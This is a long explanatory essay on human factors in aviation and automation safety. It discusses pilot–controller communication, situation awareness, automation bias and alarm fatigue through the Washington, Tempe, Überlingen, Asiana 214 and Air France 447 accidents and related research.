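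The controller's expectation also rested on experience. Under visual separation, a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for staying clear of it. Without visual separation, the controller would have had to keep the helicopter and the jet at least one and a half miles or 500 feet apart. A former manager said the tower relied on pilots to stay clear of other aircraft "99% of the time". This had worked so often that the controller could reasonably turn to other aircraft once the instructor had accepted that responsibility.

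Different groups also understood the route itself differently. McKenny reports that Army pilots wrongly assumed that the route's altitude limits kept them clear of airliners. A representative of police and medical helicopter operators said his group did not expect the limits to do this, and that their procedures banned flying under planes on final approach. Investigators asked four of the airline's pilots based in Washington about the routes. One knew them in detail, one knew only that they existed, and two had never heard of them. These differences persisted because the airliners' charts did not show the helicopter routes and the helicopter chart did not show the airliners' approach paths.

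### Confirmations that carry no information

A confirmation is informative only if people are less likely to give it when it's false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 per cent of helicopter crews have identified the right plane when a controller points it out, and all of those crews report it in sight. If only 10 per cent of the crews that haven't identified it also say "in sight", hearing the phrase raises the chance that a crew has the right plane from 70 to 96 per cent. If 95 per cent of them say it, the chance rises only to 71 per cent.

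Helicopter crews near Washington had a reason to report traffic in sight early, because a crew that couldn't see the traffic might have to wait. An experienced Army instructor, who was not on the accident flight, admitted reporting distant traffic in sight 15 to 20 seconds before he saw it, and added, "I can't be the only one." Controllers had also got used to these reports. In November 2024 inspectors heard a controller tell landing planes that helicopters had them in sight before the helicopter crews had reported it.

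The NTSB called this a normalisation of deviance, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined after the Challenger disaster for a gradual drift away from the rules. Each early "in sight" saved time and did no visible harm, so people had no reason to stop. A more useful reply would include something the pilot could know only by looking, such as "I have a jet at ten o'clock, turning towards runway 33."

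The instructor could also have admitted his uncertainty inside the helicopter. Army crews say "no joy" when they have not found the traffic. He would have known the phrase, since he had taught a class on crew coordination five days earlier. But if he had mistaken another light for the traffic, he may not have felt uncertain enough to say it.

### Information that only one person has

Psychologists study a related problem with hidden profiles, decisions in which the best choice becomes clear only when people combine what each of them knows. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. The best candidate was chosen by 83 per cent of the groups when every student read all the information, but by fewer than a quarter when the researchers divided his good points among the students.

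Probability partly explains why a group can spend most of its time on what everybody already knows, even if nobody is hiding anything. If each person in a group of four has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has about a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of being mentioned at least once, compared with 30 per cent for a fact known to only one. In a 2012 analysis of 65 studies, Li Lu and colleagues found that groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the information.

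The facts at Washington were divided in a similar way. The controller knew that the jet was circling to runway 33 and that a helicopter was on Route 4. Only the instructor could have known that he was unsure which plane was which. The jet's display would have shown an aircraft a mile ahead and 200 feet lower. The comparison is limited, because the students could talk freely, while the two crews could not hear each other. The tower used separate frequencies for planes and helicopters, so the helicopter crew did not hear the jet's crew accept runway 33 and repeat their landing clearance.

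On a single frequency, people would have shared more information, but more of them would also have transmitted at once and blocked each other. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study the change before requiring it. It also recommended equipment that would reveal blocked transmissions.

### Readback and its limits

The usual protection against a lost message is a closed loop, in which the sender gives an instruction, the receiver repeats it in a readback, and the sender checks the readback and corrects any mistake. After the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, a proper readback would have included the word "behind". The instructor's reply left it out, but helicopter crews usually replied that way, and the controller accepted it. If he had noticed the missing word, he could have repeated the instruction with nearly 15 seconds left.

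Checking a readback is a monitoring task, and people are bad at noticing rare errors. Kim Cardosi, who analysed control tower recordings for the FAA in the 1990s, found that pilots read back fewer than 1 per cent of messages incorrectly, and that controllers failed to correct a sizeable share of those errors.

A readback also shows little more than whether the listener heard the words. Earlier in the flight, the helicopter crew correctly read back the air pressure setting the controller gave them for their altimeters, but the altimeter probably still showed the wrong height. Similarly, the instructor could have repeated "pass behind the CRJ" perfectly while looking at the wrong plane. To reveal that kind of error, the listener has to say what he understands in his own words, and the speaker needs enough time to listen.

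### Measuring awareness

Nobody can observe situation awareness directly, so researchers test it in simulators. In Endsley's method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, they freeze the simulation at moments participants can't predict and blank the screens. They ask questions at each of the three levels, such as where the helicopter is, whether any aircraft are too close and which two will come into conflict next. They then score the answers against the computer's record of the true state of the simulation.

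Researchers can also compare team members' answers with one another. If two members disagree, at least one has a mistaken picture. Two members who agree may both be right or both be wrong, so a score based only on agreement would miss an error that everyone shares.

One objection to freezing the simulation is that it tests memory, and a skilled controller may not memorise an altitude that is always on the screen. Francis Durso and colleagues developed an alternative that leaves the displays on and measures how quickly people answer questions. Neither method is practical during a real emergency. A high score is also only weak evidence that someone will do the task well. In the early 2020s, Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues analysed many studies and found an average correlation of roughly 0.25 between scores and performance.

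The evidence about shared knowledge is somewhat stronger. In 2010 Leslie DeChurch and Jessica Mesmer-Magnus combined 65 studies of team cognition, which includes shared mental models and knowledge of who knows what. Team cognition had a correlation of roughly 0.4 with team performance, which corresponds to about 16 per cent of the variation in performance between teams. It still predicted performance after they took account of how the teams behaved and how motivated they were. But a correlation can't show whether shared knowledge improves performance or results from it.

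John Mathieu and colleagues had 56 pairs of students fly simulated combat missions. The pairs whose mental models were more alike later performed better, apparently because they coordinated better. Bryan Edwards and colleagues found in 2006 that the accuracy of a pair's mental models predicted performance better than their similarity did. Training that only makes a team think alike could therefore spread a mistake. If every Army pilot had believed that Route 4's altitude limit kept helicopters clear of jets, they would have shared a mental model that was wrong.

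### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain an accident?

The NTSB's statement of probable cause includes the tower team's "loss of situation awareness". In 2004 Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected to explanations of this kind. Investigators infer from a missed conflict that the controller had lost awareness, then use that loss to explain why he missed it. Dekker and Hollnagel argued that such an explanation only renames the outcome and is almost impossible to disprove. Calling it a "loss" also encourages hindsight, because it means comparing what the controller knew with what investigators found out later.

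Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that awareness and performance are different things and researchers measure them separately. A pilot can understand a situation perfectly and still fly badly, or misunderstand it and fly well by luck. Endsley also defended the idea in 2015, arguing that critics had misread her three levels as a rigid sequence.

Their reply works well for simulators, where researchers can test awareness before anyone knows how the exercise will end. It is less convincing for accidents, because nobody paused work in the Washington tower to question the staff. An investigator needs evidence of what people believed that doesn't depend on the collision. The supervisor's memory of one helicopter at a time is such evidence, because the radar and radio records would contradict it even if the aircraft had not collided. The assistant's note-taking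 shows what she was doing, but not what she believed about the traffic. Both details are more informative than the phrase "loss of situation awareness".

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues disagree with Endsley. They argue that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, which loses it when information doesn't reach the part that needs it. On this view, team members need compatible pictures more than shared ones. The Washington collision fits this description well. The helicopter's pilots carried tablets with an app that, according to a later simulation, would have produced an alert 48 seconds before impact. But Army pilots rarely looked at their tablets when flying low at night, and their helmets couldn't receive the app's audio.

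Endsley answers that a tablet holds data but isn't aware of anything, since only a person can understand what the data mean. The two sides disagree more about the word "awareness" than about what to do, because she also holds that people need to share only the information that their jobs have in common. Either account would support the NTSB's recommendation to make traffic alerts in military aircraft audible to the crew.

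## Trusting automation when it is silent and ignoring it when it sounds

Controllers in the Washington tower had heard many conflict alerts for aircraft in no danger, which gave them a reason to take the next one less seriously. Operators also have reason to feel safe while an alarm is silent, because silence usually means that nothing is wrong. The same device can therefore lead people both to ignore its alarms and to trust it too much, although these look like opposite problems.

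### Reliance and compliance

Joachim Meyer's 2004 paper *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting because an alarm sounds, and reliance means doing nothing because it is silent. Ideally, compliance would depend only on how often there is a hazard when the alarm sounds, and reliance only on how often there is none when it is silent.

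These two rates can be very different. A monitor might make 100,000 checks for a hazard present in 1 of every 1,000. It might detect 99 per cent of hazards and give a false alarm on 5 per cent of safe checks.

| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 4,995 | 5,094 |
| Silence | 1 | 94,905 | 94,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The chance that an alarm is true is 99 / 5,094, or about 1.9 per cent. When the monitor is silent, it is right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. An operator who has used it for years has therefore learned, correctly, that the next alarm is probably false and that silence is almost certainly safe.

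The alarm is still useful, because a hazard is about 19 times as likely after an alarm as before it. Investigating is worthwhile if it could prevent harm more than about 51 times the cost of investigating. Better detection would barely change these figures. Even if the monitor caught every hazard, only 2 per cent of its alarms would be true, because safe checks far outnumber hazards and produce nearly all the alarms. Cutting false alarms from 5 per cent of safe checks to 0.1 per cent would make about half of the alarms true. But designers usually do that by raising the alarm threshold, which makes the monitor miss more hazards.

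### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because it has usually worked. Automation bias means giving an automated recommendation more weight than the other evidence warrants. Either can lead to an omission error, in which someone misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. People make a commission error when they act on incorrect automated advice.

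Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both problems in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and argued that both stem from how people allocate attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring, and it affects experts as well as novices. Someone can also look at a reading that contradicts the automation and not take it in.

In an experiment that Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 1993, people missed more of an automatic engine monitor's failures when they had other tasks to do. Volunteers who supervised the monitor while tracking a target and managing fuel caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 80 per cent when its reliability kept switching between high and low. People who had only the monitor to watch caught nearly all of them.

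In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested whether a computer aid causes people to miss things they would otherwise have seen. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students performed a simplified flight task with 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

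The aid did not flag six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41 per cent), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3 per cent). For six other events, the aid gave wrong instructions. Students who had it followed an average of 3.92 of these (65 per cent), although the correct information was on the screen.

Over all 100 events, students with the aid averaged more correct responses than those without it, 88.7 against 83.7. The aid raised the average from 71.9 to 83.0 on the 88 events it handled properly, but lowered it from about 11.8 to 5.6 on the 12 it got wrong. The published abstract reports that people without the aid did better, which is true only of those 12 events. Whether the aid is worth having therefore depends on which events matter. It would do more harm than good if the few hazards it missed were the ones that could kill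 someone.

The students thought the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent, so too much confidence in it doesn't fully explain their errors. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

### Pilots, and newer studies with AI

Professional pilots, who have more reason to check carefully than students working for course credit, have made similar errors in simulators. In a study that Mosier, Skitka and Heers reported in 1998, airline pilots experienced with highly automated cockpits missed roughly half of the automation failures that the researchers had planted. When the simulator displayed a false engine-fire message, pilots shut the engine down even though its other indications were normal. Some later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there. A pilot's sincere account of having checked is therefore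 weak evidence that the check took place.

Newer studies suggest that the size of automation bias depends heavily on the task and on who is doing it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, though its list of nine includes one reference twice. All four studies that did not find it used experts on tasks like their own work. Most of those that found it used online workers with no stake in the answer, or experts on unfamiliar tasks. This count ignores the size of the studies, but the pattern suggests that some laboratory results overstate the problem among people doing their own jobs.

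The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and people who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets and members of the public made their own identification before seeing AI advice. They switched to a wrong recommendation at rates of only 3.9 and 9.0 per cent in the two groups. Answering first may have protected them, but the tasks differ too much to compare these rates directly with the 65 per cent in the 1999 experiment. The study also couldn't measure omission errors, since everyone received advice.

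### The test-vehicle death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB found that the operator had looked at her phone on and off throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it.

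The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was crossing the car's path. It recognised an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left.

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second at this point before acting, because engineers worried that false alarms would make it brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The operator heard an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The delay reduced false alarms but kept the car silent for longer, and Uber depended on a person to watch the road during that silence.

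The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. A camera recorded the operators, but the company rarely reviewed the footage. Some months earlier, it had also stopped putting a second employee in each car.

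Long stretches of uneventful driving make a phone more tempting, and an employer can predict that some operators will give in. This is true even though a company could see the crash as one person's misconduct, since watching a phone is different from a slow decline in attention and this operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

### When it is reasonable to watch less

A person with several jobs has to ration attention, and watching something that almost never fails takes time from the other jobs. If one glance in 10,000 catches a failure, glancing is worthwhile only if catching that failure matters more than 10,000 times as much as the time one glance takes. Most people would sensibly leave a printer unwatched at that failure rate, but a car that could kill a pedestrian needs far more watching even if it fails just as rarely.

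The psychologist Neville Moray used this reasoning in the early 2000s to criticise research on complacency. Someone who checks each display as often as they should will still miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove the person was complacent. Researchers need to work out how often the person should have looked and compare that with how often they did.

Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey did something close to this in 2008. They had 24 participants run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults, and recorded which readings each participant opened to verify the diagnosis. Participants generally opened fewer than they needed, and those who later followed a wrong diagnosis had checked the least. This is stronger evidence of complacency than a count of misses, because the researchers measured the checking itself.

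The 1999 experiment is less clear on this point. Students may have thought it reasonable to put most of their effort into the tracking task. But following a wrong instruction is harder to justify, since one glance at the correct gauge on the same screen would have revealed the mistake.

People also tend to overestimate how much they can learn about rare failures from experience. An operator who has supervised 1,000 trips without a failure can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. That might be good enough for the printer, but not for the car. As with the nurse who keeps quiet, someone other than the operator bears most of the risk.

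An aid's silence is even less informative when nobody has asked it to look for the hazard. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four AI models 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a separate dangerous finding. When asked to report all significant findings, the models mentioned the dangerous one nearly every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in 8 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The cases were artificial and other AI models scored most of the answers, so these rates may not hold in a hospital. Still, a doctor who knows only that a model is good at finding dangerous conditions could easily be falsely reassured by its silence.

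### Alarms that are usually false

Hospital alarms are often as unreliable as the imaginary monitor's. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 adults in intensive care over 31 days, more than 2.5 million in total. Most appeared only on a screen, but about 187 a day sounded at each bed, or one every eight minutes. Nurse researchers examined 12,671 alarms that signalled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged 89 per cent of them false. Research cited in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* puts the share of false alarms between 86 and 99.5 per cent.

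Alarm fatigue is the slowing or loss of response that comes from hearing too many alarms, and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has linked it to deaths. But *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure it and lack good evidence on how closely it follows the number of alarms. A 2024 survey of 70 German nurses, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. However, such a small survey could miss a real difference, and days worked are a crude measure of alarms heard.

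James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that most participants in their experiments responded to about the same percentage of alarms as were true. This is a poor strategy when missing a hazard has serious consequences. An operator who did this with the imaginary monitor, answering a random 1.9 per cent of its alarms, would catch about two of the 99 hazards it had detected.

People may instead check every alarm, which has its own drawback. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had students track a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. Some had no aid, some had a perfect one, and others had one of two aids that were right 60 per cent of the time. One of these gave many false alarms but never missed a failure, while the other missed most failures but never gave a false alarm.

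Students with the false-alarm aid still reported 93 per cent of the real failures it signalled, against 96 per cent for students with the perfect aid, so they were not ignoring it. But overall they distinguished failures from normal readings less well than students with no aid. They also tracked the target worse than students with the perfect aid, even before any alarm had sounded, apparently because they were watching the gauge while the aid was silent. They did not need to, because this aid never missed a failure.

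False alarms had therefore reduced reliance as well as compliance, although ideally the two are independent. The groups had only eight students each, so this needed confirming. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had tracked the eye movements of pilots flying simulated drones in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Frequent false alerts drew the pilots' gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

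*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) found the same asymmetry with aids that made both kinds of error. Students searched blurred images for a target after seeing a red or green cue. They relied on the green cues when 95 per cent of red cues were right, but stopped relying on them when only 75 per cent of red cues were right, even though the green cues were just as accurate. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on how students responded to red ones.

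The students received feedback after every trial, so they could see both kinds of mistake equally well. The researchers suggest that people may fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm, and may stop trusting reassurance as soon as they have any doubt about the system.

### How reliable an aid has to be

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon estimated from 20 studies that a diagnostic aid has to be right about 70 per cent of the time to be better than no aid. The 2006 experiment fits this estimate, since aids that were right 60 per cent of the time made performance worse on average. The 1999 experiment implies a threshold of about 80 per cent, assuming that students would use a less reliable aid in the same way. The aid there raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points on each event it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 on each event it got wrong, so the gains and losses would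 cancel out if it were wrong about 20 per cent of the time.

A very reliable aid may leave people less prepared for its rare misses. In the 1999 experiment, the aid seldom failed to announce an event, but students missed 41 per cent of the events it left out. In the 2006 experiment, the aid missed 80 per cent of failures, and students caught nearly all of them by themselves. The tasks were different, but people seem to watch more closely when they know an aid is poor.

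A single reliability figure is also misleading when hazards are rare. The imaginary monitor is right on 95 per cent of its checks, far above the threshold, yet 98 per cent of its alarms are false. A broken monitor that never sounded would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Anyone choosing an alarm needs to know how often it is right when it sounds and how often it is right when it is silent, with both figures based on how often the hazard really occurs.

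People also often give a good aid too little weight. In the 2012 experiment, the students would have scored higher by simply following the cues. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* found that people combined their own judgement with an accurate aid's less efficiently than two people combined their judgements with each other. But in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students kept responding to warnings that carried no useful information. Telling participants to trust the automation less would have worsened performance in the first two studies and improved it in the third.

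### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo plane were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was working two positions, and maintenance had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him of the conflict. He noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev crew to descend.

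Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance equipment on the two planes issued coordinated instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the DHL plane to descend. The DHL crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who didn't know about the automated instructions, told them again to descend. The planes collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board, many of them schoolchildren.

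The crew had two conflicting instructions and followed the controller's instead of the alarm's. Earlier false alarms don't seem to have been the reason. Following the controller was a reasonable habit for most purposes, because a controller can see traffic that a crew can't. But here the equipment on the two planes was exchanging information directly, and the controller didn't know what instructions it had given either crew.

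The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so the controller's instruction would probably have worked if the DHL plane had stayed level. The automated instructions would also have worked if both crews had followed them. The planes collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the DHL crew followed the automated system. No pilot could have prevented this just by judging the equipment's reliability more carefully, because the safe choice also depended on what the other crew would do.

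German investigators found that the rules given to pilots were incomplete and partly contradictory. Under the Tupolev's flight manual, the equipment was a backup to the controller's instructions. After the 2001 near miss in Japan, in which a crew had also obeyed the controller, Japan asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to clarify the rules, but ICAO had not done so by the time of the collision. In 2003 it made clear that pilots must follow the equipment's climb or descend instruction even when a controller tells them otherwise.

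This rule suits an alarm that is rare, coordinated between aircraft and too urgent to debate. It would be a bad one for an intensive care monitor, because staff would spend the day responding to false alarms.

### What reduces these errors

Experiencing automation failures during training appears to reduce complacency. In the 2008 process-plant experiment, participants who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses in training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could be wrong. The training did not eliminate complacency, and the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last through months of correct advice.

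Telling people to check the automation has worked less well. In a later experiment, Skitka told some students that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and showed some of them the word "Verify" alongside each one. Neither measure significantly reduced commission errors, nor did adding a second crew member. Teaching students about the two kinds of error and how to prevent them reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors. This may be because nothing prompts people to check when an instruction is missing, whereas a wrong instruction gives them something specific to check.

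Holding people accountable can also help, depending on what they are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for other things, such as their tracking. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to professional pilots. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, though this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check. An airline therefore can't assume that announcing a new audit will make its pilots feel accountable in the same way.

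Graded alarms change the equipment instead of the operator. They use different signals for likely and unlikely hazards, so people can respond to them differently. Suppose the imaginary monitor used an urgent tone for its strongest readings, and this tone sounded for 80 of the 99 detected hazards and 100 of the false alarms. About 44 per cent of urgent tones would then be true, compared with 1.9 per cent of all alarms. In 2014 Rebecca Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded and ordinary alarms in an experiment where participants also had a second task. With graded alarms, participants trusted the system more, complied with its alarms more often and did better on both tasks.

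The drawback is that operators would have even more reason to ignore the low-priority alarms than they had to ignore the original alarm. In the example, the remaining 19 detected hazards would be spread among 4,914 low-priority alarms, of which only 0.4 per cent would be true. A hospital or airline that introduces graded alarms therefore has to decide who will check the low-priority ones, and how soon.

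## Losing track of what the automation is doing

The autopilot and related equipment on an airliner can be in dozens of modes, and pilots often have only a few letters on a screen to tell them which. An alarm is easier to read because it is either sounding or silent. Mode confusion means believing that an automated system is in one mode when it is in another. It can lead a pilot to make a situation worse by doing what the situation seems to require.

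### How a mode changes without anyone noticing

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots of highly automated airliners in the 1990s, drew attention to indirect mode changes, which happen without a direct command from the pilot. An autopilot may stop climbing because the plane has reached its target height, or change mode because a pilot has altered some other setting. Pilots can miss these changes because they did not knowingly make them.

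The feedback can also be weak. On many airliners, a short label on the main display names each mode, and a box appears around the label for about ten seconds when the mode changes. Pilots who are looking elsewhere during those seconds later see only the label. Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eye movements of experienced Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator study published in 2007. The pilots watched basic readings such as speed and height far more than the mode labels, and often missed automatic mode changes.

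A single control can have different effects in different modes. On the Airbus A320, the same knob sets an angle of descent in one mode and a rate of descent in another. At 150 knots, a plane descending at 3.3 degrees loses about 880 feet a minute. If a pilot dials the same digits in the other mode, the plane descends at 3,300 feet a minute, nearly four times as fast. In January 1992 an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg descended at about that rate into a mountain, killing 87 people. Investigators thought confusion between the two modes was a likely explanation but could not prove it.

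### Why taking over is hardest when it is needed

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, then rely on people to take over when the automation fails. Operators who rarely control a system by hand lose skill at it, but a situation the automation can't handle probably requires more skill than usual. They also need to know what the system has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects has to start flying at once, without that preparation.

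As automation becomes more reliable, operators get less practice at taking over from it. Suppose, hypothetically, that an autopilot hands over unexpectedly once every 1,000 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year faces a handover about every 15 months. If engineers make the autopilot ten times as reliable, the pilot faces one less than once every 12 years. The improvement still lowers the total risk from handovers unless each one becomes at least ten times as dangerous. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

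### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, in clear weather, a Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The sequence of events below comes from the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* and a Flight Safety Foundation article about a presentation by two of the investigators.

The pilot flying was an experienced Airbus captain training on the 777, which he had flown for 33 hours. An instructor beside him commanded the flight and served as pilot monitoring, and a first officer observed from the seat behind. The airport's glideslope, a radio signal that shows pilots the correct descent path, was out of service. The trainee had never flown this kind of approach in a real 777 without a glideslope, and he told investigators he was "very concerned" about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot says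 landing was 'very stressful' before crash*.

About five nautical miles from the runway, the plane was much too high. To descend faster, the trainee selected "flight level change", a mode in which the autopilot flies towards the altitude the crew has set. He had apparently forgotten that he had set it to 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier, in case they had to abandon the landing. The plane was below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb.

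He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. The autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to keep a chosen speed, then switched to a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the throttles wherever the pilot puts them. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator, explains that Boeing added HOLD so pilots could adjust the power for a while without switching the autothrottle off. The trainee believed the autothrottle would start controlling the speed again. He also thought it would always add power if the plane flew too slowly, but that protection didn't work in HOLD.

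All three pilots missed the change. The trainee was supposed to call out the mode he had selected, which would have prompted the others to look at the labels, but he didn't. The instructor was busy setting the flaps. The investigators thought the training had also blurred the instructor's and trainee's roles, so that the instructor started more actions than a pilot monitoring normally would and the trainee deferred more than usual.

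At 500 feet the speed was 137 knots, exactly right for the approach, but it was falling quickly. Anyone who only glanced at it would have been reassured. The engines were at idle, and the plane was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of the roughly 700 needed to stay on the right path. Asiana's rules required a go-around at this point, but nobody called for one. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the crash, the speed had dropped to 110 knots by the time the plane was at 90 feet.

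The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice that the speed was too low, and the trainee took at least 24. Both thought the autothrottle was controlling it. The trainee also missed a cue he might have felt in his hands. Pilots of a 777 use the trim to relieve the force needed on the control column, and once the plane is trimmed, they can feel the column pull as it slows. The trainee hadn't trimmed the plane, possibly because he was used to an Airbus, which doesn't need manual trimming. He was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force, so a few more pounds were easy to miss.

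The observer did speak up, as someone did in nearly all the accidents Noort and colleagues examined. AOPA, an American pilots' association, reports that he called "sink rate, sir" more than once. His warning was correct, but it described the descent, not its cause. A pilot can quickly reduce a high descent rate by raising the nose, but with the engines at idle that also makes the plane lose speed. Saying "the engines are at idle" would have pointed to the mistake all three pilots were making.

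### The late go-around

The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but they didn't start a go-around until they were below 100 feet, when the plane could no longer complete one. At descent rates between 700 and 1,200 feet a minute, a plane takes five to nine seconds to descend 100 feet. Each pilot thought the other was responsible for starting the go-around, and the airline's policies were inconsistent about who had the authority.

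In an interview published by KQED, the trainee said the instructor had the authority, adding, "that is very hard to explain, that is our culture." He had also worried that the runway's guidance lights would show he was too low and that he would fail his training flight. Culture may have contributed, but the instructor really was in command, and the first officer at Lubbock hesitated similarly at an American airline. The hesitation also came at the end of the sequence. Earlier, at 500 feet, the crew had more time and a clear rule they could have followed without knowing about HOLD.

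Other pilots besides the trainee had misunderstood the autothrottle. AIN's *Asiana 214*, a news article about the investigation, reports that an Asiana instructor knew of at least three earlier cases of confusion. Cox replied that Boeing had used the same logic on its large airliners since the early 1980s. That record suggests the confusion is rarely fatal, but it doesn't show that pilots understand the system. A ground instructor had warned his students, including this trainee, about the missing protection. The warning apparently didn't help the trainee on a busy approach, so explaining a confusing mode more thoroughly may not be enough.

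### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, set out what happened in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The captain had gone to rest eight minutes before the emergency began, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The copilot at the controls had to fly by hand at night, in cloud and light turbulence. If he had kept the nose and engine power roughly where they were, the plane would probably have flown on safely. Instead he pulled the nose up, and within a minute the plane had climbed about 3,000 feet and was stalling.

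The loss of reliable speeds had also changed how the plane responded to its controls. In what Airbus calls normal law, the flight computers prevent a stall even if a pilot holds the sidestick fully back. In alternate law, which now applied, the same movement can stall the plane. The pilot monitoring read out the change, but the BEA thought the pilot flying might not have understood what it meant. If he still believed the plane couldn't stall, he had reason to think the stall warning was false.

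The equipment and the crew made each other's problems worse, as the table shows.

| Time after autopilot disconnected | Equipment | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 s | Messages list the systems that have stopped working, but none identifies the bad airspeed data | The pilot monitoring reads the messages and initially misses the climb |
| 42 s | Guidance bars reappear and call for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute | Nobody reads out the new mode, and the pilot flying probably follows the bars |
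| 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously | Nobody mentions it, and the pilot flying adds power and keeps the nose up |
| 1 min 32 s | The two sidesticks move independently | The pilot monitoring takes control, and his colleague takes it back without a word |
| About 1 min 40 s | The stall warning stops as the measured speed falls below 60 knots | The captain returns and has to work out what has happened |
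| About 2 min 12 s | Lowering the nose makes the warning start again | The pilot flying later raises the nose, and the warning stops |

The guidance bars went through an indirect mode change. They normally show a pilot where to point the nose, and during the cruise they had been set to hold the plane's height. They disappeared when the speed data became unreliable, then returned by themselves in a mode that called for a climb. The pilot flying may have assumed that they were still guiding him back to the cruising height. The flight recorder didn't store the bars' position, so the BEA had to reconstruct it, and the claim that he followed them is an inference.

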